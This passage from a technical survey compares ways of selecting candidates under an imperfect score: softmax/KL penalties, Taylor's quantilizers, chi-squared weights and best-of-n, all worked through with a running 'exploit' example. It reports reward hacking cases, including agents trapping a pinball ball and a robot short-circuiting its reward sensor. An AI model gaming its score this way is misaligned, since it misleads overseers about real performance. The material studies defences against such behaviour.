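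Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the law along with its first correction. The problem there is to find how far a simulation's result could move if the true distribution lay within a given KL divergence of the assumed one, which is mathematically the same as selecting for score under a budget. For small divergences,

gain ≈ σ · √(2 KL) + κ₃ · KL/(3σ²),

where κ₃ is the average of (r − E_P[r])³ under P. It is positive when P has a long tail of high scores. At β = 0.5 in the running example, the square-root term gives 0.256, the corrected formula 0.270, and the exact gain is 0.271. At β = 2 the approximations break down: they give 2.05 and 2.95, against an exact gain of 3.41. Rare high scores make selection more productive than the variance under P suggests, and in the example those scores belong to exploits.

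For normally distributed scores the law is exact at every temperature. If r has mean μ and standard deviation σ under P, multiplying its density by exp(βr) and completing the square gives

exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)) · exp(βr) = constant · exp(−(r − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²)).

If the candidates' scores are normally distributed with variance σ², the scores after selection are also normal, with the same variance and a mean higher by βσ², where β = 1/λ. The divergence is β²σ²/2, so raising the mean by k standard deviations takes a divergence of k²/2 nats. Suppose that the configurations a search program proposes have accuracies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. At λ = 4 points, selection raises the mean by 4 points, with a divergence of half a nat. Halving λ doubles the gain to 8 points and quadruples the divergence to 2 nats. A divergence budget of ε nats corresponds to λ = σ/√(2ε), a relation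 that also appears in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

If the score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed, the real gain is h²βσ², where h² is again the fraction of the score's variance that reflects real differences. Because that fraction is the same at every temperature, this kind of measurement noise never makes sharper selection harmful. The reversal in the running example requires large errors concentrated among the highest-scoring candidates.

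Scores that aren't normal can still obey an upper bound of the same shape. For any selection rule, the identity behind the optimality theorem implies

gain ≤ [ψ(β) − βE_P[r]]/β + KL/β.

If the bracket is at most Kβ²/2 for every positive β, the right-hand side is at most Kβ/2 + KL/β. Minimizing this over β gives gain ≤ √(2K · KL), which *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) uses to measure how far a policy is from the best one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a square-root bound for language models whose scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under some normal distribution. K is at least σ² and may be much larger. In the running example it is about 1.40, three times σ².

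These results help explain the square-root growth of reward that Korbak and colleagues could not account for and that researchers have also found with best-of-n. The exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that this scaling is not universal, but their claim that it disproves the scaling is too strong. For normal scores, both divergences in the formula equal β²σ²/2, and the formula reduces to the square-root law. The law also holds approximately for small β when the score has sufficiently light tails.

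### The two limits

As λ goes to infinity, all the exponential factors approach 1, so Q approaches P. As λ goes to zero, Q concentrates on the candidates with the top score, and any that tie share the probability in proportion to P. On a finite list, the divergence then approaches −log p, where p is the total probability of the top candidates under P. In the example, this limit is 6.91 nats, the divergence of always choosing an exploit. With a finite number of draws, the low-temperature limit is best-of-n, which may miss the highest-scoring candidate.

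When scores have a maximum, lowering the temperature eventually adds little to the expected score. The total gain from β = 0 to infinity is the maximum score minus the mean under P, which is 4.40 points in the example. This gain equals the area under the curve of variance against β, so the area is finite and the variance can't stay large indefinitely. On a finite list, the variance decays exponentially at a rate set by the gap between the two highest scores. In the example, only 0.05 points are left to gain by β = 3.

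The expected score approaches its maximum more slowly when the candidates form a continuous range. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses scores that depend on a single feature of the candidate and have a maximum, and finds that the variance falls in proportion to 1/β². For a score that is parabolic near its peak, the variance is about 1/(2β²), and adding up the remaining gains gives a shortfall from the maximum of about 1/(2β). Each halving of the temperature therefore halves the shortfall and adds about 0.35 nats to the divergence. The divergence has no upper limit in this case, because P gives the exact peak zero probability. Normally distributed scores have no maximum, and their expected value keeps rising with β without levelling off.

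A given β doesn't correspond to a fixed divergence. Phan and colleagues show that for scores between 0 and R the divergence stays below βR, but it can be far lower. In one experiment they kept the eight possible outcomes, their probabilities and the range of scores the same, and changed only which outcomes scored high. The divergence was relatively small when likely outcomes had the high scores and much larger when rare ones did. A team that reuses a β from an earlier project may therefore move much further from P than it did in that project. Choosing β from data avoids this problem, provided the data include the candidates that matter.

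### Tempering the reference distribution

Softmax selection has one setting, which controls how much the score counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second one for how much P counts:

Q(x) ∝ P(x)^α · exp(βr(x)).

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary softmax selection. At α = 0 the reference distribution P has no effect, as if every candidate were equally likely beforehand. Values above 1 sharpen P, and as α goes to infinity with β fixed, Q concentrates on the single most likely candidate under P. Negative values favour candidates that are unlikely under P.

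The formula is equivalent to softmax selection with the adjusted score

r(x) + λ(α − 1) · log P(x),

so everything above applies to it once the adjusted score replaces r. For α greater than 1, the extra term is a charge for rarity. The selector can still draw candidates from P and choose among them by softmax, but it must now be able to compute P(x) for each one. A language model supplies this number for its own answers. A search program that edits earlier configurations usually doesn't.

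If each type in the running example is a single candidate, the exploit's share at α = 2 and β = 2 is 1.1% instead of 71%. Much of that drop comes from weaker selection overall, since the mean score is only 1.19. Ordinary softmax selection reaches the same mean score at β = 0.88, where the exploit's share is 3.8% and the KL divergence from P is 0.29 nats, compared with 0.36 nats for the tempered version. Tempering therefore gives the exploit a smaller share at the same mean score, but it is no longer on the frontier of score against divergence.

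The benefit depends on exploits being individually rarer than good candidates. Suppose the good type consists of a thousand equally likely variants, while the exploit is still one candidate. Ordinary softmax selection is unaffected, and at β = 2 it favours the exploit over all the good variants together by 4 to 1. With α = 2, the odds become 41 to 1, because squaring each variant's small probability makes the group's total weight a thousand times smaller than that of a single good candidate with the same total probability. Long answers are also penalized, since every additional word lowers their probability. Wang and colleagues average the log probability over the length of the answer in their mathematics experiments to avoid this bias.

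Their clearest test of the two exponents uses multiple-choice science questions with images. They paired a vision-language model with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set, fitted α and β on 200 questions with known answers, and evaluated the result on 4,041 others. On its own, the model was right 63.4% of the time when they sampled its answers and 66.1% when they took its most likely answer. The fitted combination generally did better than either the model or the scorer alone. With a highly accurate scorer, the best α was close to zero. With a mediocre one, α was larger, so the model's confidence counted for more. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best β was negative because a high score was then evidence against an answer.

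With α fixed at 1 and β not allowed below zero, the fit gave such a scorer no weight. That restricted version is essentially the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues. The experiment shows that the second exponent can help when a scorer makes frequent errors among at most five possible answers. It doesn't test an error that affects one candidate in a thousand, which a calibration set of 200 questions could easily miss.

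## Hard quantile cutoffs and the penalty they optimise

At λ = 1 in the running example, softmax selection makes an exploit 60 times as likely as under P. A quantile cutoff instead caps every candidate's density ratio at 1/q, and it has the highest mean score of any rule that respects the cap. Jessica Taylor proved this and posted about it in September 2015. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

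### The exact rule

Write G(x) for the probability, under P, of a score strictly above r(x), and T(x) for the probability of a score equal to r(x). Taylor's rule is

Q(x) = P(x)/q if G(x) + T(x) ≤ q,

Q(x) = 0 if G(x) ≥ q,

Q(x) = (P(x)/T(x)) · (1 − G(x)/q) otherwise.

In the last line, candidates tied at the cutoff score share the leftover probability in proportion to P. With Carey's arbitrary order, some tied candidates keep their full weight and others get none.

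How the selector treats ties doesn't change the mean score, but it can change the divergence. At q = 0.65 in the running example, the fair, good and exploit types together receive 76.9% of the probability and the poor type gets the remaining 23.1%, for a mean score of 0.93. If all poor candidates share that remainder, the KL divergence from P is 0.15 nats. If the poor type consists of many separate candidates and the selector keeps only 30% of them, the divergence is 0.43 nats.

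### The bound on hidden costs

No candidate's density ratio exceeds 1/q. This is clear above and below the cutoff. For candidates tied at the cutoff, the ratio is (q − G)/(qT), which is less than 1/q because q − G is less than T. So for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ P(x)c(x)/q = E_P[c]/q.

Applying the selector doesn't require knowing the cost. Conversely, if a rule keeps the expected cost under Q to at most 1/q times the expected cost under P for every non-negative cost, then it does so for the cost that equals 1 at one candidate x and 0 elsewhere, so Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q. Bounding all hidden costs in this way is therefore equivalent to capping the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) at 1/q.

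In the running example, let the hidden cost be the amount by which the score overstates the true value. It is 15 points for an exploit with a true value of −10 and zero for every other type. The average cost under P is 0.015. A 10% cutoff raises it to 0.15, exactly ten times as much, and softmax selection at λ = 1 raises it to 0.90.

The condition that costs are never negative matters more than it may seem. It fails when the score understates the value of some candidates. Carey extends the guarantee to scores that understate by at most b points. If the average overstatement under P, net of any understatement, is at most k, then

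E_Q[v] ≥ E_Q[r] − k/q − (1/q − 1) · b.

The proof adds b to the cost so that it can't be negative, applies the bound, and subtracts b again. Suppose the score is right on average under P, so that k = 0, but can understate the true value by up to one point. With a 10% cutoff, the guaranteed mean true value of the selected candidates is nine points below their mean score, because selection might keep the overrated candidates and discard the underrated ones that balanced them. Carey proves that if neither overstatement nor understatement has a limit, only P itself has any guarantee. If overstatement is limited but understatement isn't, the best guarantee comes from either always taking the top score or leaving P unchanged, never from a cutoff in between.

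Ordinary measurement error understates about as often as it overstates. The original bound still applies if understatements are counted as zero, but it is loose. For normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the average overstatement under P is then 0.40s, so the bound allows an average of up to 4.0s after a 10% cutoff. The actual average can't exceed 1.755s, the mean of the top tenth of the error distribution. The bound is more informative when errors are rare and large.

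### The highest score under the cap

The quantile cutoff has the highest mean score possible under the cap. It starts with the highest-scoring candidates and gives each as much probability as the cap allows, P(x)/q, until the probabilities sum to 1.

A short argument shows that nothing does better. Let Q_q be the cutoff, t the score at which it falls, and Q any other distribution that respects the cap. Consider the sum

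Σ (Q_q(x) − Q(x)) · (r(x) − t).

Where r(x) is above t, Q_q already has the maximum permitted probability, so both factors are non-negative. Where r(x) is below t, Q_q is zero and neither factor is positive. Candidates at t contribute nothing. The whole sum is therefore at least zero. Since Q_q and Q both add up to one, the terms in t cancel, which leaves

E_{Q_q}[r] ≥ E_Q[r].

Any other rule with the same mean score can differ from the cutoff only in how it divides probability among tied candidates.

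### Optimising against the worst error

Taylor's second interpretation, in a post from January 2016, starts from an assumption about the score. Suppose that its average absolute error under P, E_P[|r − v|], is at most k, and that an adversary may distribute this error over the candidates in the most damaging way. Overstating candidate x by d points uses up P(x) · d of the adversary's allowance and lowers the mean true value by Q(x) · d. The damage per unit of allowance is the density ratio, so the adversary puts all the error where the ratio is largest. The guaranteed true value is

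E_Q[r] − k · max Q(x)/P(x).

A quantile cutoff gives the highest expected score for any given largest ratio, so the best response is a cutoff at some q, which guarantees E_Q[r] − k/q. In Taylor's version, the selector can also do nothing, for a value of zero, so it acts only if this guarantee is positive.

With k = 0.015, the average error in the running example, the best choice is q = 0.1, which gives a mean score of 2.03 and a guaranteed true value of 1.88. That is also the actual mean true value, because all of the invented error falls on candidates with the largest density ratio. If k were above 0.103, the best cutoff would be 0.5, and if it were below 0.003, the best rule would be to choose an exploit every time. The guarantee depends on how accurately k is estimated.

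An assumption about average error has the advantage of being weaker than a limit on each candidate's error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider a uniform limit but reject it because it fails in all their examples. In one, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They instead limit the number of states with corrupt rewards, and conclude that quantilizing may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Other assumptions lead to other rules, and if errors can grow quickly enough near the top of the score range, the best rule may also discard the highest scores.

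Softmax selection has a similar worst-case interpretation. Applying the optimality theorem for softmax to the error r − v gives, for every Q,

E_Q[v] ≥ E_Q[r] − λ KL(Q‖P) − λ log E_P[exp((r − v)/λ)].

The last term doesn't depend on Q, so softmax selection maximises this guarantee. But that term is an exponential average, in which an error of 15 points at λ = 1 counts 3.3 million times as much as no error. In the example, the guarantee is −7.19, while the mean true value is 0.43. The softmax guarantee is useful only if large errors are exponentially rare under P, whereas the cutoff's guarantee needs only a small average error.

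### From softmax to the cutoff

Taylor connected the two rules through Rényi divergence, a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The divergence of order α is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(Q(x)/P(x))^(α−1)].

The Rényi divergence D_α(Q‖P) becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, large density ratios Q/P dominate the average in its definition, and it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Maximising E_Q[r] − λD_α(Q‖P) therefore gives softmax selection at α = 1 and a quantile cutoff at α = ∞.

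For orders in between, suppose that the designer fixes a budget for D_α. Setting the derivative of the corresponding Lagrangian to zero shows that the best density ratio is proportional to

(r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for scores above some level t, and is 0 below it.

As α grows, the exponent goes to zero, and all candidates above t get the same ratio. As α falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, t decreases, and the weights approach exp(r/λ), just as (1 + r/(nλ))ⁿ does for large n. The order α of the divergence therefore determines how strongly the rule separates very high scores from high ones.

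Penalising the order-infinity divergence with a weight λ works less well than capping it. In the running example, a λ above 0.87 leaves P unchanged, one between 0.61 and 0.87 keeps the top half, and one below 0.61 selects exploits every time. No λ produces the 10% cutoff, because the logarithm adds 0.69λ to the penalty for each halving of q, whether from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. If the penalty is instead k times the largest ratio itself, as in Taylor's adversarial argument, the 10% cutoff is optimal for every k between 0.003 and 0.103.

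The cap also prevents desirable large increases in probability. Taylor gives the example of an AI that imitates how a person fills in a Sudoku grid but can't reason like one, so its imitations are almost never correct. A cutoff will seldom produce a correct solution unless q is tiny. A rule with a finite order can produce one, but it may do so by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the imitation did, with little assurance that a person would fill it in those ways.

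### The chi-squared penalty

At order 2 the Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), where

χ²(Q‖P) = E_Q[Q(x)/P(x)] − 1

is the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, maximise E_Q[r] − (λ/2) · χ²(Q‖P) when choosing among a language model's answers. The solution is

Q(x) = P(x) · max(0, (r(x) − t)/λ),

with t set so that the probabilities add up to one. The weights grow linearly with the score because the marginal charge for a higher density ratio is proportional to the ratio. For scores between 0 and R, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/λ, whereas under softmax selection ratios can approach exp(R/λ).

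The chi-squared penalty suits a selector that knows the mean squared error of the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[|r − v|] ≤ √(E_P[(r − v)²] · (1 + χ²(Q‖P))).

Huang and colleagues measure a selector's shortfall relative to a better target distribution. They prove that when the mean squared error under P is ε², no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than ¼ · ε · √C, where C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the target from P. Linear weights achieve this limit up to a constant factor if λ is set well. Softmax weights can fail to achieve it at any temperature, a result they take from earlier work. They also show that best-of-n can achieve it up to a logarithmic factor when C is close to the largest density ratio of the target to P.

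Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On school mathematics questions scored by a weak reward model, linear weights raised accuracy by 0.9% over the unselected model, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With a stronger reward model, the two methods did about equally well on all three benchmarks. They tuned λ but kept n fixed, which favours linear weights, and many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suspect that the benchmarks are partly responsible. If every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal selector samples from P restricted to the right answers. Its density ratio is the same for every right answer, so C equals the largest ratio and best-of-n should already do well.

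Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the chi-squared penalty by assuming only that the score and the true value have a positive correlation ρ under P. With σ_r and σ_v as their standard deviations under P, they prove that

(E_Q[v] − E_P[v])/σ_v ≥ (1/ρ) · [(E_Q[r] − E_P[r])/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(Q‖P))].

This bound is informative in the running example, where the correlation is 0.78. For softmax selection at λ = 1, the bound limits the fall in mean true value to 0.17 points, and the actual fall is 0.16. For linear weights at λ = 0.735, which have the same KL divergence, it guarantees a rise of at least 0.33 points, and the actual rise is 0.53.

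Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties by training agents with reinforcement learning in five simulated tasks, from traffic control to chatbot training. They report results for each penalty at its best setting. For chatbot training, they used a larger reward model's score as the true value. The median score was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 before training and 9.16 without any penalty. Chi-squared had a larger advantage in a small grid world, but a KL penalty gave the best result in a pandemic simulation. Across the tasks, using a penalty mattered much more than the choice of divergence. *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to the square root of χ², with a strength of σ_r · √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this formulation.

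### What the rules pay for a higher score

For normally distributed scores, keeping only the top 10% raises the mean by 1.755 standard deviations at a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.30 nats. Softmax selection needs 1.755²/2 = 1.54 nats for the same increase, and linear weights need about 1.87. With the full 2.30 nats, softmax selection would raise the mean by 2.15 standard deviations.

In the running example, the following rules all have a KL divergence of 0.43 nats.

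| Selection | Poor | Fair | Good | Exploit | Mean score | Largest density ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff, q = 0.65, some poor candidates dropped | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.2% | 0.2% | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| Cutoff, q = 0.54, poor candidates share the remainder | 7.3% | 74.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 1.12 | 1.9 |
| Linear weights, λ = 0.735 | 9.0% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 0.7% | 1.23 | 7.0 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 20.3% | 44.1% | 29.6% | 6.0% | 1.33 | 60 |

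Softmax selection has the highest mean score, as the theorem requires. But 0.30 points of that mean come from exploits, which have no value to the user. That is more than softmax's lead over linear weights or over the cutoff at q = 0.54.

The ranking reverses if the designer limits the largest density ratio instead. With a limit of 10, the cutoff reaches a mean score of 2.03, while softmax selection reaches only 0.90 because β can't exceed about 0.54. For normally distributed scores, softmax selection can't meet any such limit, because exp(βr) has no maximum. Neither rule is more efficient in general, and the choice depends on whether KL divergence or the largest ratio better measures what could go wrong.

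### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the normal game score, which let the agent collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a strategy the designer did not want.

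The reference distribution came from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, for values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the flawed score.

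The maximising agents gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance than they did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The results also don't follow the theory, since the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

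Small samples may explain part of this. A 1% cutoff leaves 38 recordings in Hopper and about four in Video Pinball, too few to train a good imitator. A selector that picks from finished candidates drawn from P doesn't have that problem. The experiments support using the cutoff to protect against maximising a bad score, but give little evidence that it improves on the reference distribution.

### Objections and replies

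Some critics argue that a cutoff only limits the bits of optimisation. Choosing from the top 1/2ⁿ narrows the field by n bits, so a 10% cutoff provides 3.3 bits and a 1% cutoff 6.6. A perfect optimiser limited to answers slightly longer than n bits would score at least as well, because it could list draws from P with a fixed pseudo-random generator and give the position of the first one in the top 1/2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write down. Conversely, if P favours short programs, the best n-bit answer has a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ, so a cutoff at about that level does as well as the optimiser. The cutoff would then be just another way of restricting an AI's output, which safety researchers had already judged inadequate.

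This equivalence holds for scores, but the guarantee concerns true value. If the best-scoring short answer x is an exploit, the restricted optimiser always chooses it, while a cutoff chooses it with probability at most P(x)/q. The two rules are similarly risky only if P already gives short exploits a substantial probability, which is a reason to choose P carefully.

An older worry is that an agent that accepts any good enough option might build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under P. With a 10% cutoff, the bound limits the probability of delegation to at most ten times its probability under P.

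*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing adds little to the model that supplies P. A language model trained on human writing can already propose what a capable person would do. Filtering its proposals more strictly produces more powerful actions, but they are less typical of the model, which weakens the assurance of safety. Filtering is also expensive, because 1/q samples provide only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about ten bits for a thousand samples. A larger model might achieve more for the same money.

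A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise directly, not safer than the generative model they sample from. That is the right comparison for a team that would otherwise deploy its top-scoring candidate, and it matches the pattern in Carey's experiments. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid drawing many samples each time.

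The objection about computation applies even more strongly to exact softmax selection. A standard way to sample from Q is to draw candidates from P and accept each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The expected number of draws equals the largest ratio, so in the table above the cutoff at q = 0.54 needs about two draws and softmax selection needs about 60. Soft best-of-n uses fewer draws but only approximates softmax selection. For step-by-step decisions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a generalised quantilizer, provided the hidden costs of different steps are independent.

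Contrary to another commenter's objection, the guarantee doesn't require an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action. Individual costs can be arbitrarily large as long as their average under P is finite, though the theorem does need a limit on how much value is understated. But even a finite average may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, since then even an unfiltered draw from P has a high expected cost, and a 10% cutoff may multiply that cost by ten.

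## Variance when selecting from a finite pool

Selection involves three kinds of variance. The scores of the selected candidates vary from one selection to the next, even with perfect knowledge of P. A finite pool of draws represents P imperfectly, so the outcome depends on which candidates the pool contains. Each score may also contain measurement error, which changes that candidate's odds of being selected.

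### Spread of the selected scores

When scores are normally distributed, softmax selection shifts the distribution up without narrowing it, while a quantile cutoff makes it much narrower. The following rules all raise the mean by about 1.75σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score under P.

| Selection | Gain in mean score | Variance after selection | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
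| Softmax, λ = 0.57σ | 1.755σ | 1.00σ² | 1.54 |
| Linear weights | 1.755σ | 0.31σ² | 1.87 |
| Best-of-15 | 1.736σ | 0.30σ² | 1.77 |
| Cutoff, q = 0.1 | 1.755σ | 0.17σ² | 2.30 |

Suppose the configurations a search program proposes have a mean accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 4 points. Softmax selection and the cutoff both raise the mean to 77%, but the standard deviation stays at 4 points with softmax selection and falls to 1.6 with the cutoff. Softmax selection picks a configuration worse than the original mean about 4% of the time, and the cutoff never does. Softmax selection also picks one above 82%, three standard deviations over the original mean, 10.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the cutoff.

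Reducing the variance increases the KL divergence from P. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the top 10% has a KL divergence of 2.01 nats from P, of which 0.47 comes from the reduced variance. Softmax selection has the lowest divergence for its mean because it changes the shape of P as little as possible.

When the score is noisy, the cutoff has a smaller advantage in consistency than in the table. If the score is the true value plus an independent normal error, and h² is again the fraction of the score's variance that reflects real differences, softmax selection leaves the variance of the true values at h²σ². A 10% cutoff reduces it to h²(1 − 0.83h²)σ². With h² = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71σ after softmax selection and 0.54σ after the cutoff.

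Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select and modify a population of candidates, use both rules under other names. Truncation selection is the quantile cutoff, and Boltzmann selection is softmax selection. In a 1995 report, Blickle and Thiele derived the selection intensity, selection variance and loss of diversity of several schemes, including truncation. Selection intensity is the gain in mean score in units of σ, and selection variance is the variance after selection as a fraction of the variance before. For a normal distribution cut off at z standard deviations above the mean, with intensity I, the selection variance is

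1 − I · (I − z).

With z = 1.28 and I = 1.755, this gives the 0.17 in the table. Loss of diversity is the share of candidates that leave no copies in the next population. Motoki (2002), in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, found that tournament selection, which is best-of-n with the current population in place of P, loses many more candidates than Blickle and Thiele had estimated. Even if 100 candidates have equal chances, filling 100 places by random draws with replacement misses about 37 of them. Lost diversity matters for a search that continues from the survivors, but not for a team choosing one configuration to deploy.

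For Boltzmann selection, one more derivative of log Z shows how the spread changes:

dVar_Q(r)/dβ = E_Q[(r − E_Q[r])³].

The right-hand side is the third cumulant, which measures skewness. It is zero for a normal distribution, so the variance stays constant as selection gets sharper. If high scores form a long tail, the variance rises at first. In the running example, the 10% cutoff has a mean score of 2.03 and a variance of 0.09. Softmax selection at the same mean has a variance of 2.6, almost 30 times as much, and most of it comes from exploits.

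The same equations describe growing populations. If each type x starts with share P(x) and grows exponentially at a constant rate r(x), its share after time β is P(x) · exp(βr(x))/Z, so time takes the place of inverse temperature. In *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025) derive relations of this kind by adding variation between individuals to Malthus's model of population growth, and use them to calculate the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of fitness far into the future.

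### From the exact distribution to a pool of draws

According to the formula for normal scores, lowering the temperature raises the mean without limit. *The dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a simple learning problem* (Rattray and Shapiro, 1996) calls a similar conclusion about infinite populations nonsense, because selection can't take a population beyond its best existing member. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean, so no temperature can give a larger average gain with a pool of 16. Weak selection also gains slightly less than the formula implies, because the average variance within a pool of n draws is (1 − 1/n)σ². For small β, the gain is about βσ²(1 − 1/n).

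*A theory of multipopulation genetic algorithm* (Messias and Morais, 2018) extends a finite-population theory of this kind to several populations that exchange members. Its predictions from the first three cumulants agreed well with averages over 1,000 runs of four populations of 100 members each. But selection in those runs was very weak, and such approximations work best when selection is weak.

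Soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates from P and applies softmax weights to them, has an exact output distribution. Write w(x) for exp(r(x)/λ), so that Z is the average of w under P. The probability that the rule returns x is n times the probability that the first draw is x and that the rule selects it:

Qₙ(x) = P(x) · w(x) · E[n/(w(x) + w(X₂) + … + w(Xₙ))].

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this formula to bound the distance from the exact softmax distribution Q*. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so replacing the sum by its expected value can only lower the right-hand side. Writing D(x) for the density ratio Q*(x)/P(x), which equals w(x)/Z, we get

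Q*(x)/Qₙ(x) ≤ 1 + (D(x) − 1)/n.

Now take logarithms and average over Q*. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of D under Q* is E_P[w²]/Z². Hence

KL(Q*‖Qₙ) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(r/λ) under P, its standard deviation divided by its mean. CV² is also the chi-squared divergence of Q* from P. The finite pool therefore does most damage when a few candidates carry very large weights.

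For normally distributed scores, CV² is exp(β²σ²) − 1, which grows rapidly as the temperature λ falls. With 100 draws, the bound is 0.017 nats at λ = σ, 0.19 nats at λ = 0.57σ and 4.4 nats at λ = σ/3.

For scores between 0 and 1, there is also a version that requires no knowledge of P:

KL(Q*‖Qₙ) ≤ sinh²(1/(2λ))/n.

The worst-case bound guarantees a divergence of at most ε whenever λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε), which is 0.27 for 100 draws and ε = 0.1. Because the bound covers the worst possible distribution of scores, it can be too loose to be useful. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.04 and λ is also 0.04, the bound for 100 draws is about 180 million nats, while the estimate from the actual CV is 0.017 nats if the accuracies are roughly normal.

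*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* claims that the 1/n rate in the KL bound is the best possible. The bound is correct, but this claim is not. For large n,

Qₙ(x)/Q*(x) ≈ 1 + (1 + CV² − D(x))/n.

The correction averages zero under Q*, so its first-order contribution to the KL divergence is zero, and the divergence is about Var_{Q*}(D)/(2n²). The paper supports its claim with an example of two outcomes that score 0 and 1, but the calculation omits the CV² term, which is as large as the terms it keeps. If the outcomes are equally likely and λ = 1, soft best-of-n with ten draws returns the higher-scoring one 71.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for exact softmax selection. The divergence is 0.0009 nats, and the bound is 0.021. The paper also claims that the difference in probabilities shrinks no faster than 1/√n, but in the same example the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n.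 Soft best-of-n is therefore a better approximation than the paper claims when n is large compared with the largest density ratios.

They also show that if scores are never negative and no density ratio exceeds M + 1, the mean score of soft best-of-n falls short of the exact softmax mean by at most a fraction M/(M + n). In the two-outcome example with ten draws, the bound is 4.4% and the actual shortfall is 2.7%.

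### What best-of-n does with the same draws

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If there are no ties, let u be the fraction of P that scores below a candidate. The candidate wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its density ratio is n · u^(n−1). Under the selection distribution, log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

KL(Qₙ‖P) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

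For n = 16, the best-of-n formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the base distribution of 1.84 nats. Later work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh showed that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. When several draws tie for the top score, selection has less effect and the divergence is smaller.

Ignoring the size of the scores can keep best-of-n below the frontier, as in the earlier three-outcome example, where the outcomes score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820.

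| Selection | Low | Middle | High | Mean score | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P unchanged | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 31.6% | 49.8% | 18.5% | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Exact softmax, λ = 0.34 | 46.7% | 19.3% | 34.0% | 0.318 | 0.42 |

Best-of-4 achieves two thirds of the gain possible at its KL divergence. It makes the middle outcome two and a half times as likely, although that outcome scores little more than the lowest one. Softmax selection barely changes the middle outcome's probability and makes the highest one nearly seven times as likely.

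Soft best-of-n can't reproduce this softmax distribution from four draws, because the high outcome must be selected 34% of the time but appears among four draws only 18.5% of the time. It appears among nine draws 37% of the time, which is barely enough, so a close approximation takes considerably more draws. The advantage of soft best-of-n over best-of-n is that the temperature λ can change the strength of selection while n stays fixed. Best-of-n can select more strongly only by drawing more candidates. In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, Kobayashi (2026) notes that this is a problem for robots, whose controllers need a constant computation time.

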